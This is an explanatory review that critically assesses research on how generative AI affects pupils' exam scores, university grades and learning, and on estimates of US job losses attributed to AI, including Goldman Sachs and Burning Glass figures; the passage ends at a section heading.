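The Zhongkao, taken at the end of grade 9, determines which high school pupils in China attend, and the Gaokao, taken at the end of grade 12, determines their university. Panels of experts from outside the county write and grade both exams. The study's abstract reports losses of 24 percent on the Zhongkao and 18 percent on the Gaokao, but those figures apply only to pupils who had used AI for at least two years. The average loss among all users was much smaller.

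| Effect in June 2025 | Grade 9 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance exam, all users, difference-in-differences | −7% | −7% |
| Entrance exam, all users, regression with controls | −5% | −5% |
| Entrance exam, two or more years of use, difference-in-differences | −24% | −18% |
| Entrance exam, two or more years of use, regression | −23% | −14% |
| Monthly exam, all users | −14% | −11% |

Without controls, the regression gives losses of 6 and 5 percent, but the newsletter reports that "overall student performance" fell by 24 and 18 percent. Those larger figures apply only to long-term users. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* also gives them without this qualification.

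Strömberg and colleagues argue that entrance-exam losses build up slowly because these exams cover several years of material. A pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI. This is plausible, but the estimates for two or more years of use come from pupils who said they had started by June 2023, when few pupils used AI. Doubao, one of the chatbots these pupils use most, launched only in August 2023. The best pupils also tended to start a few months earlier than the weakest and had larger losses, so part of the apparent growth in losses over time may reflect who started early.

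Researchers cannot check for a pre-trend in the entrance exams, because each pupil takes each exam only once. On the monthly exams, they can check whether pupils' scores were already slipping three months before the pupils started using AI. The same check on the June 2025 entrance exams would need pupils who started in September 2025, but the survey took place in June and so counts those pupils as never having used AI.

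The difference-in-differences estimate uses a monthly exam as the "before" score and the entrance exam as the "after" score. It assumes that, without AI, moving from a teacher's exam to a provincial one would have changed both groups' scores equally. The best support for this part of the study is a placebo test using the grade 12 pupils' Zhongkao scores from June 2022, when future AI users and non-users differed by only 0.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.35. The gap of about 5 percent three years later suggests that something affected the users' scores in between, though not necessarily AI.

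### Pupils who remember using AI before ChatGPT

Strömberg and colleagues consider how pupils could have misremembered when they started using the app. If pupils had reported a month that was too late, their scores would have started falling before it, which did not happen. Reporting a month that was too early, perhaps because they registered long before using the app seriously, would make the loss appear more gradually but not change its eventual size.

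Both replies assume that errors in the reported dates are unrelated to exam results. But a pupil whose marks dropped in spring 2024 may remember that spring as the time she began relying on a chatbot. The drop would then appear just after the reported date, with no pre-trend. Pupils could prevent this problem by looking up the date they registered, but the researchers couldn't see whether they did.

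Some pupils' reported dates of first use are hard to believe. One group said they first used generative AI in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT or any of the five chatbots most popular in the county. Yet by early 2023, this group's estimated loss was already around 25 percent.

A few of the pupils who reported starting early may have reached ChatGPT that winter through a VPN, but this is unlikely to have caused such a large loss within three months. Others may have meant an older app that looks up homework answers, or misdated a later start. There were too few early starters to affect the overall average much, but their results resemble a failed placebo test, because the method finds a large "AI effect" when hardly any AI was available.

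### Other causes of falling marks

Something else might have caused pupils both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank gives the example of parents who move away for work, whose children often do much worse at school when left behind. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a shock like this would also affect pupils who don't use AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used it. Among 212,370 observations without AI, a pupil's average score fell by 12 percent or more over a comparable period only four times.

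This is a strong argument against sudden shocks as the main cause. If one new user in twenty had lost 20 percent because a parent moved away, that would explain only one of the 20 points. The same argument applies to pupils who get their first smartphone and spend their evenings on games, unless pupils nearly always start using the chatbot when they get the phone. Demombynes also expects shocks to have played at most a minor role.

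Teachers might have made exams easier as their pupils fell behind. Easier exams would probably hide part of the loss, because they leave less room for differences between pupils. Strömberg and colleagues checked for this using county-wide exams, in which all pupils in a grade answer the same questions. The estimated loss on these exams was 23 percent, so differences between teachers' exams don't explain the result. Henkel (2026) points out in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* that the study still gives little information about the quality of the exams.

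AI users could also affect their classmates, for example by distracting them. The study checks whether non-users' scores changed as more of their classmates started using AI. Going from no classmates using AI to all of them using it changed non-users' scores by an estimated −1.1 points (95 percent confidence interval about −3.3 to +1.1). Spillovers within classes are therefore small compared with a 20-point loss. But the regression has a constant for each month, so it can't detect an effect on non-users across the whole county.

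The comparison group, pupils who don't use AI, is about a fifth of the total, or over 5,000 people, which is enough for a precise estimate. But these pupils may be unusual in a county where four in five use AI, perhaps because they have strict parents or no phone of their own. They were slightly more likely to be girls and to come from poorer families, but the two groups were very similar on the characteristics the researchers could measure.

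Adding pupils who had not started yet to the comparison group would make it less dependent on never-users, who may be unusual. With this larger group, the study reports an effect of −20.05 percent with a standard error of 0.41, exactly the same as with never-users alone. The estimates and standard errors for homework scores and homework time also match to two decimal places between the two groups.

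In the early months, pupils who would start later far outnumbered those who never did, so the results should differ at least slightly. The table may list the same estimates twice, in which case it provides no check. A simple two-way fixed-effects regression, which does use later starters for comparison, also gives −20.06 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, despite that method's known problems with staggered adoption.

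### How large is 1.4 standard deviations?

In education research, 1.4 SD is an enormous effect. Demombynes compares it with a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which found a gain of 0.31 SD. Strömberg and colleagues reply that averaging exam scores across subjects makes their effect look larger than it would on a single exam. Pupils' averages vary less than their scores in any one subject, because a good result in history can offset a bad one in physics. If each of k subjects has a standard deviation of s, and scores in any two subjects have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

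s × √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

According to the study, averaging scores roughly halves the standard deviation, so the loss would be about 0.7 SD on the usual scale. In mathematics alone, the loss is 22 percent, or 0.84 SD. These figures can be compared more fairly with other research, but are still more than twice the Nigerian gain.

By the same formula, averaging eight subjects halves the standard deviation only if ρ is about 0.14, which would mean that pupils who are good at one subject are barely more likely to be good at another. This is odd, because school marks are usually much more closely correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging would reduce the standard deviation by only a fifth. Differences in exam difficulty between schools and between months could explain part of the low correlation, because they add variation that is specific to one subject.

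The size of the effect in standard deviations (SD) also depends on when one measures the spread of scores. The figure of 1.4 SD uses the standard deviation over the whole period, 14.7 points, which includes any gap between pupils that AI created. In September 2022 the standard deviation was only about 11 points, which would make the loss 1.8 SD.

Strömberg and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, as support for their estimate. The trial involved about 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils. Those who could use a chatbot that answered their mathematics problems directly did better than the control group on practice problems but scored 17 percent lower on a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session. Because pupils were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a chatbot can improve their performance in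 practice while reducing what they learn.

However, the similarity between 17 and 20 percent doesn't confirm the size of the Chinese estimate. The trial measured how well pupils learned a topic they had just practiced, while the Chinese study measured results in all subjects after months of use. Strömberg and colleagues find only a small effect in the first month, which they attribute to pupils needing time to learn to outsource homework. Percentages of an average are also hard to compare between exams. Losing 5 marks is a 17 percent fall if the average is 30, but only 7 percent if the average is 70.

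The drop in homework time is unlikely to explain a 20 percent loss by itself. Pupils spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, which is 5 to 6 percent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that doing exercises is an unusually effective way to learn, and that pupils who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other schoolwork too.

The differences between subjects are harder to explain. About 66 percent of pupils use AI for mathematics and 55 percent for English, compared with 30 to 40 percent for each other subject. But the largest losses are in social sciences such as politics and geography, averaging 27 percent, compared with 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. If 40 percent of all pupils use AI for geography, that is half of the AI users. The average user could then lose 27 percent in geography only if that half lost 54 percent on average,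 or if users who do their geography homework themselves also fell behind. They may fall behind because AI damages their study habits in general, but then the loss in Chinese would probably be larger.

Exam scores fell 5 percent among pupils who report using AI for up to an hour a week and 30 percent among those who report five hours or more. This pattern is consistent with AI lowering scores, but pupils decide how much to use it, and those who have lost interest in school may use it most.

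### What should have happened to the county's average?

An effect this large on most pupils in a county should be visible in its average scores. If the 80 percent of pupils using AI had all reached the full effect of 20 percent, the county's average would have fallen by 16 percent. Many had started recently, so Strömberg and colleagues calculate a smaller expected fall of 9.9 percent by June 2025, up from 3.4 percent over the two school years to June 2024. A fall of 9.9 percent is about 0.7 SD of pupils' average scores.

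Readers can't check this prediction from the study. Both figures are calculated from the estimated effect and the share of pupils using AI, not from the county's actual average over time. The published scores are also scaled so that pupils not using AI average 100, which hides changes in the raw marks. Even raw marks on teachers' exams would be hard to compare between years, because the questions change.

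If AI use lowered entrance-exam scores by an average of 7 percent among the 78 percent of pupils who used it, the average across all pupils would fall by about 5.5 percent, or 0.36 SD. It would be useful to compare this with the county's entrance-exam results since 2022, if someone could adjust for changes in difficulty. Comparing the county with the rest of its province would not be enough, because pupils elsewhere probably started using AI too.

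The closest available check is PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, whose linked scales make results comparable over time. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that 86 percent of pupils in OECD countries had used chatbots for schoolwork by 2025. PISA scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so a fall of 0.36 SD would be about 36 points. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, average scores fell by 9 points in mathematics and 14 in reading between 2022 and 2025, and didn't change in science.

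Even those falls may have little to do with AI. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that mathematics scores had already dropped by 15 points between 2018 and 2022. Many of the 86 percent may use chatbots only occasionally. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 percent of pupils use them at least weekly to help them learn. If only those pupils had suffered the average Chinese entrance-exam loss, the overall fall would have been about 21 points, still more than the actual fall in any of the three subjects.

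The PISA results suggest that losses of this size had not happened across rich countries by 2025, unless improvements elsewhere in education hid them. They don't disprove the Chinese estimate, because pupils in OECD countries may do less homework than Chinese pupils or use chatbots differently.

Among individual pupils in PISA, those who used AI for tasks such as summarizing texts or drafting scored about 20 points (0.2 SD) lower in science than those who didn't. The comparable raw gaps on the Chinese entrance exams are 0.35 to 0.38 SD. Neither gap alone shows an effect of AI, and the OECD warns that the PISA gap may reflect which pupils choose to use AI.

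Strömberg and colleagues could test their prediction more directly with data they already have. Their sample contains 524 classes, and AI use presumably spread faster in some than in others. If the full effect is 20 percent, a class where 90 percent of pupils are long-term users should score about 6 points lower, relative to its earlier results, than a class where 60 percent are. So far they have used the share of users in each class only to look for spillovers. Running the same regression on the whole class's average score would show whether class averages fall by as much as the estimated losses for individual pupils imply.

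## University grades and unsupervised coursework

In the Chinese school study, researchers could compare pupils' homework with their closed-book exams. University records usually hold only a final grade, which combines coursework and exam marks. That grade rises if a student learns more, if a chatbot writes her essay or if her teacher marks more generously. Where teachers grade on a curve, grades may not change even if the whole class learns less. To measure AI's effect on learning, researchers therefore need more than the final grade, such as a comparison of supervised and unsupervised work or a test that students took without AI.

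### More A grades in writing courses

*Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) analyzes 507,076 grades from 319 courses that a large Texas university ran every fall from 2018 to 2025. Texas law requires public universities to post their syllabi online, so Chirikov could use a language model to list the tasks in each course's fall 2022 syllabus, which came out three months before ChatGPT. A course's exposure score is the share of those tasks that involve writing or coding.

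After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points per unit of exposure, from an average of 44 percent. A full unit is the difference between a course with no writing or coding and a course consisting entirely of writing or coding. The paper's abstract doesn't define the unit. The average course scores 0.24, so the estimate implies a rise of about 3 percentage points for that course (0.24 × 13). Average grades rose by 0.12 grade points per unit on the four-point scale, or about 0.03 grade points for the average course.

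Only 7 percent of the courses have any coding tasks, so the study mostly compares courses that require a lot of writing with courses that require little. Anything else that made teachers mark essays more generously after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Chirikov's placebo test makes such an explanation less likely. He replaces the exposure score with the share of oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student, and finds no effect on grades. Seminars that require essays often require presentations too, so a general loosening of standards in seminars should have shown up in this test.

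### Separating learning from substitution

If AI does students' work for them, grades should rise most in courses where unsupervised work makes up the largest share of the grade. Suppose a chatbot raises homework marks by 10 points and leaves exam marks unchanged. The final grade rises by 6 points in a course where homework counts for 60 percent, and by 2 points where it counts for 20 percent. If the chatbot instead teaches students the subject and raises both homework and exam marks by 5 points, the final grade rises by 5 points in both courses.

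Chirikov tests this with a triple difference:

Y_ct = α_c + λ_t + β₁(Post_t × E_c) + β₂(Post_t × H_c) + β₃(Post_t × E_c × H_c) + ε_ct

Here Y is the share of A grades in course c and year t, E is exposure, and H is 1 if homework counts for more than 30 percent of the grade (the median) and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the effect of exposure in courses where H is 0, and β₃ is the additional effect where H is 1. The estimates are 1.7 points for β₁ (standard error 4.6) and 16.1 points for β₃ (standard error 6.4), so nearly all of the rise in A grades occurred in courses where homework counts for more than 30 percent of the grade.

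This is good evidence against AI having made students better at their subjects in general, but weaker evidence against narrower kinds of learning. If chatbots taught students to write better essays, for example, grades would also rise most in courses that grade essays written at home, because exams on facts do not test essay writing.

Students' choice of courses could also affect the results. Chirikov argues that stronger students moving into exposed courses would raise grades under any form of assessment. But students who want AI to do their work may seek out courses with a lot of homework. Enrollment in such courses didn't rise significantly, though the estimate is imprecise (59 more students per unit of exposure, standard error 52). Enrollment would also stay the same if one kind of student replaced another.

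The additional effect on average grades is less clear than the effect on the share of A grades. It is 0.13 points with a standard error of 0.10, which is not statistically significant. About a third of the extra 16 percentage points in the share of A grades is matched by a fall in outcomes outside the letter scale, such as withdrawals and pass/fail grades, so a change in how many students took courses pass/fail could explain part of the increase.

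### An Israeli university

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, compared courses at an Israeli university by how they assess students. They call a course AI-compatible if at least 40 percent of the grade comes from presentations or from coursework or exams done at home, and AI-incompatible if at most 10 percent does. Grades in AI-compatible courses rose relative to those in AI-incompatible courses, by 1.0 point out of 100 in the first year after ChatGPT's release and by 1.5 points in the second. The regression compares each student's grades across both kinds of course, so able students taking more AI-compatible courses can't explain the result.

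The estimates shrink under stricter comparisons. When Hausman and colleagues matched AI-compatible courses with similar incompatible ones, they found that grades rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points in the first year and by 0.5 to 0.7 points in the second, though the second-year rise was not statistically significant.

Redesigned assessments are a further problem because they can move a course from one group to the other between years. AI-compatible courses had an average grade of 90, compared with 84 for the others. If a generous marker replaces an exam with an essay, her course joins the AI-compatible group and can raise its average without any change in her marking. When AI compatibility is measured on a continuous scale, the second-year effect is statistically significant if a course's value can change over time, but falls by almost three-quarters and is no longer significant if the value is fixed.

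The Israeli and Texan results also differ on who gained. In Israel, the chance of failing a course fell by about 30 percent, and the biggest gains were near the bottom of the grade range. In Texas, A-minuses and B-pluses became As, and the share of Cs and below hardly changed. Grading rules could explain some of the difference. Hausman and colleagues find no significant effect in courses with standardized grading, where a teacher can't give everyone a higher mark.

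Hausman and colleagues also found that students who had taken AI-compatible introductory courses after ChatGPT's release scored 0.9 points higher in AI-compatible courses in their second year and 0.5 points lower in AI-incompatible ones. They conclude that early AI use may leave students less prepared to work without it. That is plausible, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss runs from about −1.2 to +0.2 points, which includes zero. Without controls for the type of course, the estimated loss is 9.2 points, so nearly all of the raw gap comes from differences between courses.

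### Grades during the pandemic

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the best treatment of pandemic grading. The study covers 1.2 million course enrollments at a public university in the American Midwest from fall 2016 to fall 2025. The researchers scored each course by the share of its 2019 grade that came from unsupervised work, so neither the pandemic nor ChatGPT could affect the score.

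The university moved online in 2020 and returned to normal only gradually, which leaves no clean period between the pandemic and ChatGPT. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore report two estimates. Compared with 2016–2019, average grades after ChatGPT's release rose by 0.010 points per unit of exposure. Compared with 2020–2022, when courses with more unsupervised work had lost ground, they rose by 0.071 points. If a share λ of that pandemic loss would have persisted without AI, the effect of AI is about

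0.010 + 0.060λ

The value of λ is unknown, and the data can't reveal it.

| Effect per unit of exposure | Average grade (0–4 scale) | Share of A grades |
|---|---|---|
| Chirikov | +0.12 | +13 points |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, compared with 2016–2019 | +0.01 (not significant) | +11 points |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues, compared with 2020–2022 | +0.07 | +3 points (not significant) |

With the pre-pandemic baseline, the estimated effect on average grades is almost zero, but the effect on the share of A grades is large, at 11 points. Both can be true because an A is worth only 0.3 grade points more than an A-minus. However, the share of A grades in these courses had been rising since 2016, so much of the 11-point increase may come from that earlier trend.

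The estimate also depends on the year of the syllabi. When Zumel Dumlao and colleagues score courses from 2022 syllabi, as Chirikov does, their estimate against the pre-pandemic baseline rises from 0.010 to 0.078 grade points. Some courses still had pandemic-era assessments in 2022, so their scores partly reflect how far they had returned to normal. Chirikov's result doesn't change when he leaves out fall 2020, but dropping that term doesn't remove the pandemic's influence on the syllabi.

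Zumel Dumlao and colleagues say they can rule out a rise of more than 0.11 grade points in a fully unsupervised course, about a third of the step from a B to a B-plus. That limit holds only if grade trends would otherwise have been parallel. They calculate that their pre-trend check had a 50 percent chance of missing a steady drift large enough to bias the estimate by 0.12 points, which is as large as Chirikov's estimated effect. If the departure from parallel trends could be as large as the biggest one before the pandemic, the range widens to between −0.53 and +0.58 points. The two studies differ more in tone than in substance, because their estimates for average grades are not statistically distinguishable.

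Their abstract suggests that teachers may have kept grades stable by adapting their courses, but the timing of changes in grading weights gives this little support. For the median student, unsupervised work made up at most half of the grade before the pandemic, nearly all of it in fall 2020 and about 60 percent by fall 2022. It has stayed between 50 and 63 percent since ChatGPT's release, so most of the return to supervised work happened before AI could have prompted it. Teachers may still have set harder assignments without changing how much they count.

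If students were handing in chatbots' work, grades should also depend less on the students' own ability. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, got grades 0.21 points higher on average in the same course. The link has not weakened detectably more in courses with more unsupervised work, and the data exclude a weakening of more than about a sixth. This check is useful, but the link could survive if stronger students also get better work out of a chatbot. Students' ratings of how well they understood their courses didn't change significantly either. Changes in their interest and workload depend on the choice of baseline.

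### Word problems and graph problems

Lenient marking can't affect how long a student spends on a problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The publisher McGraw Hill owns the platform and employs four of the five authors. The paper compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen.

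Their main regression assumes that the gap in time between word problems and graph problems grows steadily after ChatGPT's release. Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8 percent a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9 percent over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3 percent in high school and 9.0 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Before ChatGPT, college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, so an existing trend doesn't explain the fall.

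The most convincing evidence comes from comparing supervised and unsupervised tests. Many American colleges use a version of ALEKS to place new students in mathematics courses, and only some supervise it. Relative to graph problems, response times on word problems fell by 11.6 percent in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

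Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with questions that the placement test assigns at random, because it chooses the others based on a student's earlier answers. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent in supervised tests and rose by 85 percent in unsupervised ones. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25 percent fall takes a student from a 60 percent chance of answering correctly (odds of 1.5) to a 53 percent chance (odds of about 1.13).

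The learning result is much less secure than the result on study time. It rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the confidence interval for the fall runs from 2 to 44 percent. The data begin in mid-2020, so they include no period before the pandemic. They also come from different students than the study-time data, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed their practice are the ones who did worse.

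The fall in supervised scores and the rise in unsupervised ones could have different causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that hardly anything except AI could produce both. Students using chatbots during unsupervised tests would explain the rise. Weaker reading might explain the fall, because word problems require more reading than graph problems, and reading scores in the OECD's PISA tests have dropped in recent years. The supervised scores are therefore consistent with AI reducing learning, but don't establish that it did.

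### Regions where pupils use ChatGPT more

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) examines whether ChatGPT lowered American high-school students' scores on tests taken without AI. In 2023 and 2024, Google searches for ChatGPT were more than 50 percent higher during the school year than in summer. The study uses the size of this gap in each area as a proxy for how much people there used ChatGPT for schoolwork. It then checks whether areas with a larger gap had lower scores, after accounting for lasting differences between states and changes common to all states.

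It finds almost no relationship. Where the seasonal gap was 10 percentage points larger, the share of pupils who met their state's standard was higher by 0.13 points or less in mathematics, English and science. None of these differences is statistically significant. With controls for local demographics, some English results become significant, but they are positive in three grades and negative in another. The same comparison for grades 3 to 8, which serves as a placebo test because few of those children would have used ChatGPT, also gives results close to zero.

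How much harm this rules out depends on how many more pupils use AI in the high-gap areas, which nobody has measured. Suppose heavy use lowers a pupil's score by 0.2 SD, and areas one standard deviation higher on the seasonal gap have 5 percentage points more heavy users. Average scores in those areas would then be 0.01 SD lower, and about 0.4 percent of pupils would drop below a pass mark near the middle of the range. The English results narrowly exclude a fall of that size, but the mathematics results don't. If the difference in heavy users were only 2 points, neither subject's results would exclude the resulting fall.

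The seasonal gap is also a rough measure, because it reflects the share of ChatGPT use that is for education, including use by college students, rather than the amount. Random error in such a measure pulls estimates toward zero. The gap disappeared in 2025 as people used ChatGPT more for other things, so the method can't estimate effects on pupils in the years of heavier use. The separate results for college entrance tests have only 102 observations and are too imprecise to add much.

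### An experiment in which AI helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI can also increase learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and about 70 percent of that group did. Everyone then took a test without AI.

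Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead, a difference that narrowly misses conventional statistical significance (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules on the first test, and this was more common in the group with AI. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so rule-breaking does not distort the 3.9-point estimate, though that estimate is less certain.

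The gain is in line with the 0.19 SD average across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, some of which tested specially designed tutors. Wang and Fan's 2025 meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning reported a much larger figure, 0.867, but it deserves no weight. The journal retracted the paper over discrepancies in the analysis, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*.

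The experiment and the ALEKS results can both be right because the experiment held study time almost constant. Students with AI worked about as long as the others, but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. At home, a student can use AI to finish sooner and then stop studying. If AI helps her learn 15 percent more per hour but she studies for 27 percent less time, she learns about 16 percent less in total (1.15 × 0.73 = 0.84).

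What students ask the chatbot to do probably also matters. In the experiment, 61 percent of AI users only collaborated with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and they scored 0.24 SD above the control group a week later. The 9 percent who only had it do the work for them scored 0.24 SD below the control group. That group was about seven people, and students chose how to use the tool, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it is consistent with the randomized trial in Turkish high schools, where students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss in exam scores.

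Incentives may explain why so few students in the experiment handed the whole task to AI. They knew they would be tested within the hour, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. In a course graded mainly on take-home essays, a student who lets a chatbot write them may never face such a test.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust students' own accounts of what they have learned. Students with AI scored higher on the test than the control group but did not rate their knowledge any higher. Learning could therefore rise or fall while ratings in course evaluations stay steady, as they did at the Midwestern university.

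## From estimates to job-loss forecasts and policy

Finance ministers want estimates in numbers of jobs because they can't do much with a regression coefficient on an exposure score. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has supplied a widely quoted one. In April 2026, its economists estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Two months later, their figure had fallen to about 11,000. The 16,000 figure comes from a regression rather than a direct count, and it depends on assumptions about workers in jobs that AI barely affects.

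### 16,000 jobs a month

According to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), the economist Elsie Peng scored each occupation by combining a displacement score that the bank had used before with an index built by economists at the International Monetary Fund. The index measures how far AI can help with a job that still needs a person's judgment or presence. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers visit sites and do less structured work, so AI is more likely to augment their work than replace it.

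Peng then used a regression to relate the scores to employment. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Peng's estimates that substitution removed about 25,000 jobs a month and augmentation added about 9,000, for a net loss of 16,000.

The 9,000 is the less reliable figure. Judges and construction managers are among the occupations with the most potential for augmentation, but governments decide how many judges to appoint, and construction managers may be in demand because companies are building data centers. If such occupations grew for reasons like these, the regression estimate would include that growth as an effect of augmentation.

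Goldman's public summary doesn't explain how Peng turned the regression into a number of jobs. The usual method is to multiply the estimated effect by the number of workers exposed. Suppose 50 million people work in jobs at high risk of substitution and 100 million in other jobs, and employment grows 0.05 percentage points a month more slowly in the first group. Multiplying 0.05 percent by 50 million gives 25,000 lost jobs a month. This assumes that AI had no effect on the other 100 million jobs. If AI did affect them, the same difference in growth would be consistent with very different totals.

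| Monthly effect of AI | High-risk jobs | Other jobs | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other jobs unaffected | −25,000 | 0 | −25,000 |
| Everyone displaced takes another job | −16,700 | +16,700 | 0 |
| AI slows growth in other jobs too | −30,000 | −10,000 | −40,000 |

Peng thinks the true total is probably smaller than 16,000, because the estimate doesn't fully capture hiring for data centers or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. That is a fair caveat, but the last row of the table shows that the true total could also be larger. The summary gives no margin of error.

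Goldman also estimates that AI raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Over a year, 16,000 jobs a month add up to 192,000, or slightly more than 0.1 percent of the workforce. The two figures match if nearly every missing job left one person unemployed, although the share could be lower because the unemployment estimate is rounded. Unemployment rises by less when people who don't get an office job find other work, such as in a shop, or go back to college, as some may do.

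Nine months before the April estimate, Goldman's economists had seen "no sign of a significant impact on most labor market outcomes" (Fortune, 2025). AI's effect may have grown in between, but some of the change could also come from the method, because the new analysis separated substitution from augmentation and the older exposure scores did not.

### What changed by June

*Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) credits data center construction, which was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month, with the fall in monthly job losses from 16,000 to 11,000. These figures are inconsistent, because 16,000 minus 9,000 is 7,000. If the 11,000 is net of construction, losses elsewhere must have risen to about 20,000 a month.

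The two figures may also measure different things. A caption in the same article describes the 11,000 as jobs lost in AI-affected industries. In July, Goldman's Joseph Briggs put losses at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month in industries such as technology, consulting and graphic design, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026). A loss in a few industries isn't comparable with a national total from a regression on occupations, so the drop from 16,000 to 11,000 is poor evidence that AI's effect was shrinking.

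Including construction jobs can turn an estimated net job loss into a gain. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman counted 212,000 data center construction jobs added since 2022 in its spring tracker and 319,000 in December. If both counts use the same definition, the sites added about 18,000 jobs a month in between, enough to turn a net loss of 16,000 a month into a small gain. But that assumes every job on a site is additional, and an electrician who wires a data center might otherwise have wired a hospital. Most of these jobs also end when the building is finished.

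The December tracker compares those jobs with 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023. Subtracting one from the other makes little sense because layoff counts exclude jobs that employers never filled, which is where most of the evidence on young workers points. Employers may also blame AI for cuts that have other causes, and the monthly numbers vary widely. Companies attributed about 21,900 layoffs to AI in April 2026 but around 1,200 in October (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

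### 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US published a much larger estimate. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that actual white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that trend.

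Goldman's regression at least compares occupations with one another. The 1.5 million figure is the gap between current white-collar employment and its pre-pandemic trend, which the researchers extended for about seven years, so it includes everything that has affected office work since 2019. The gap equals 4.7 percent of current employment. If white-collar job growth would have slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year anyway, perhaps because the population is aging, that slowdown would explain the whole gap without any effect of AI.

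White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that the trend line predicted after that date but that did not occur, plus any shortfall from the trend that already existed by then.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may have contributed. The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute website begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers" and does not include that caution.

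Another of their findings compares industries where AI use is widespread with the broader economy. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in those industries was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. This is more informative than the 1.5 million figure, although the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which was strongest in some of the same industries. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired*, which compares more and less exposed industries, is a better starting point for estimating missing jobs.

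### Old tools, old adoption

Even a perfect estimate describes only the AI that people were using when the data were collected. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The main freelance studies end in 2023, the Danish records in 2024 and the payroll data in June 2026, so none of them covers an agent this capable.

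A higher score doesn't mean companies have handed over that share of their work. In the Census Bureau figures that Goldman compiled in spring 2026, 19.5 percent of US establishments used AI in their regular business, slightly fewer than in the previous tracker. Employment depends on both capability and adoption, and capability can multiply within a year while adoption stays flat.

Scaling an old estimate in proportion to AI use can give the wrong forecast. Suppose a study finds that employment fell 2 percent in occupations where people spent 5 percent of their hours with AI. If they now spend 15 percent, scaling gives a fall of 6 percent. The actual fall could be smaller, because people tend to start with the tasks that AI does best, so the later hours may save less time. It could be larger if better agents can finish whole projects that an older chatbot could only help with, because each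 hour of use would then replace more work. The effect could even change sign if AI used to help people in an occupation and now replaces them.

Jed Kolko, who reviewed the early research for Brookings, warns that even robust conclusions about the current generation of models could quickly become obsolete. This applies to null results as well as alarming ones. For example, the Danish finding on pay is good evidence about chatbots in 2024 but not about agents in 2027.

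### Forecasts for the next decade

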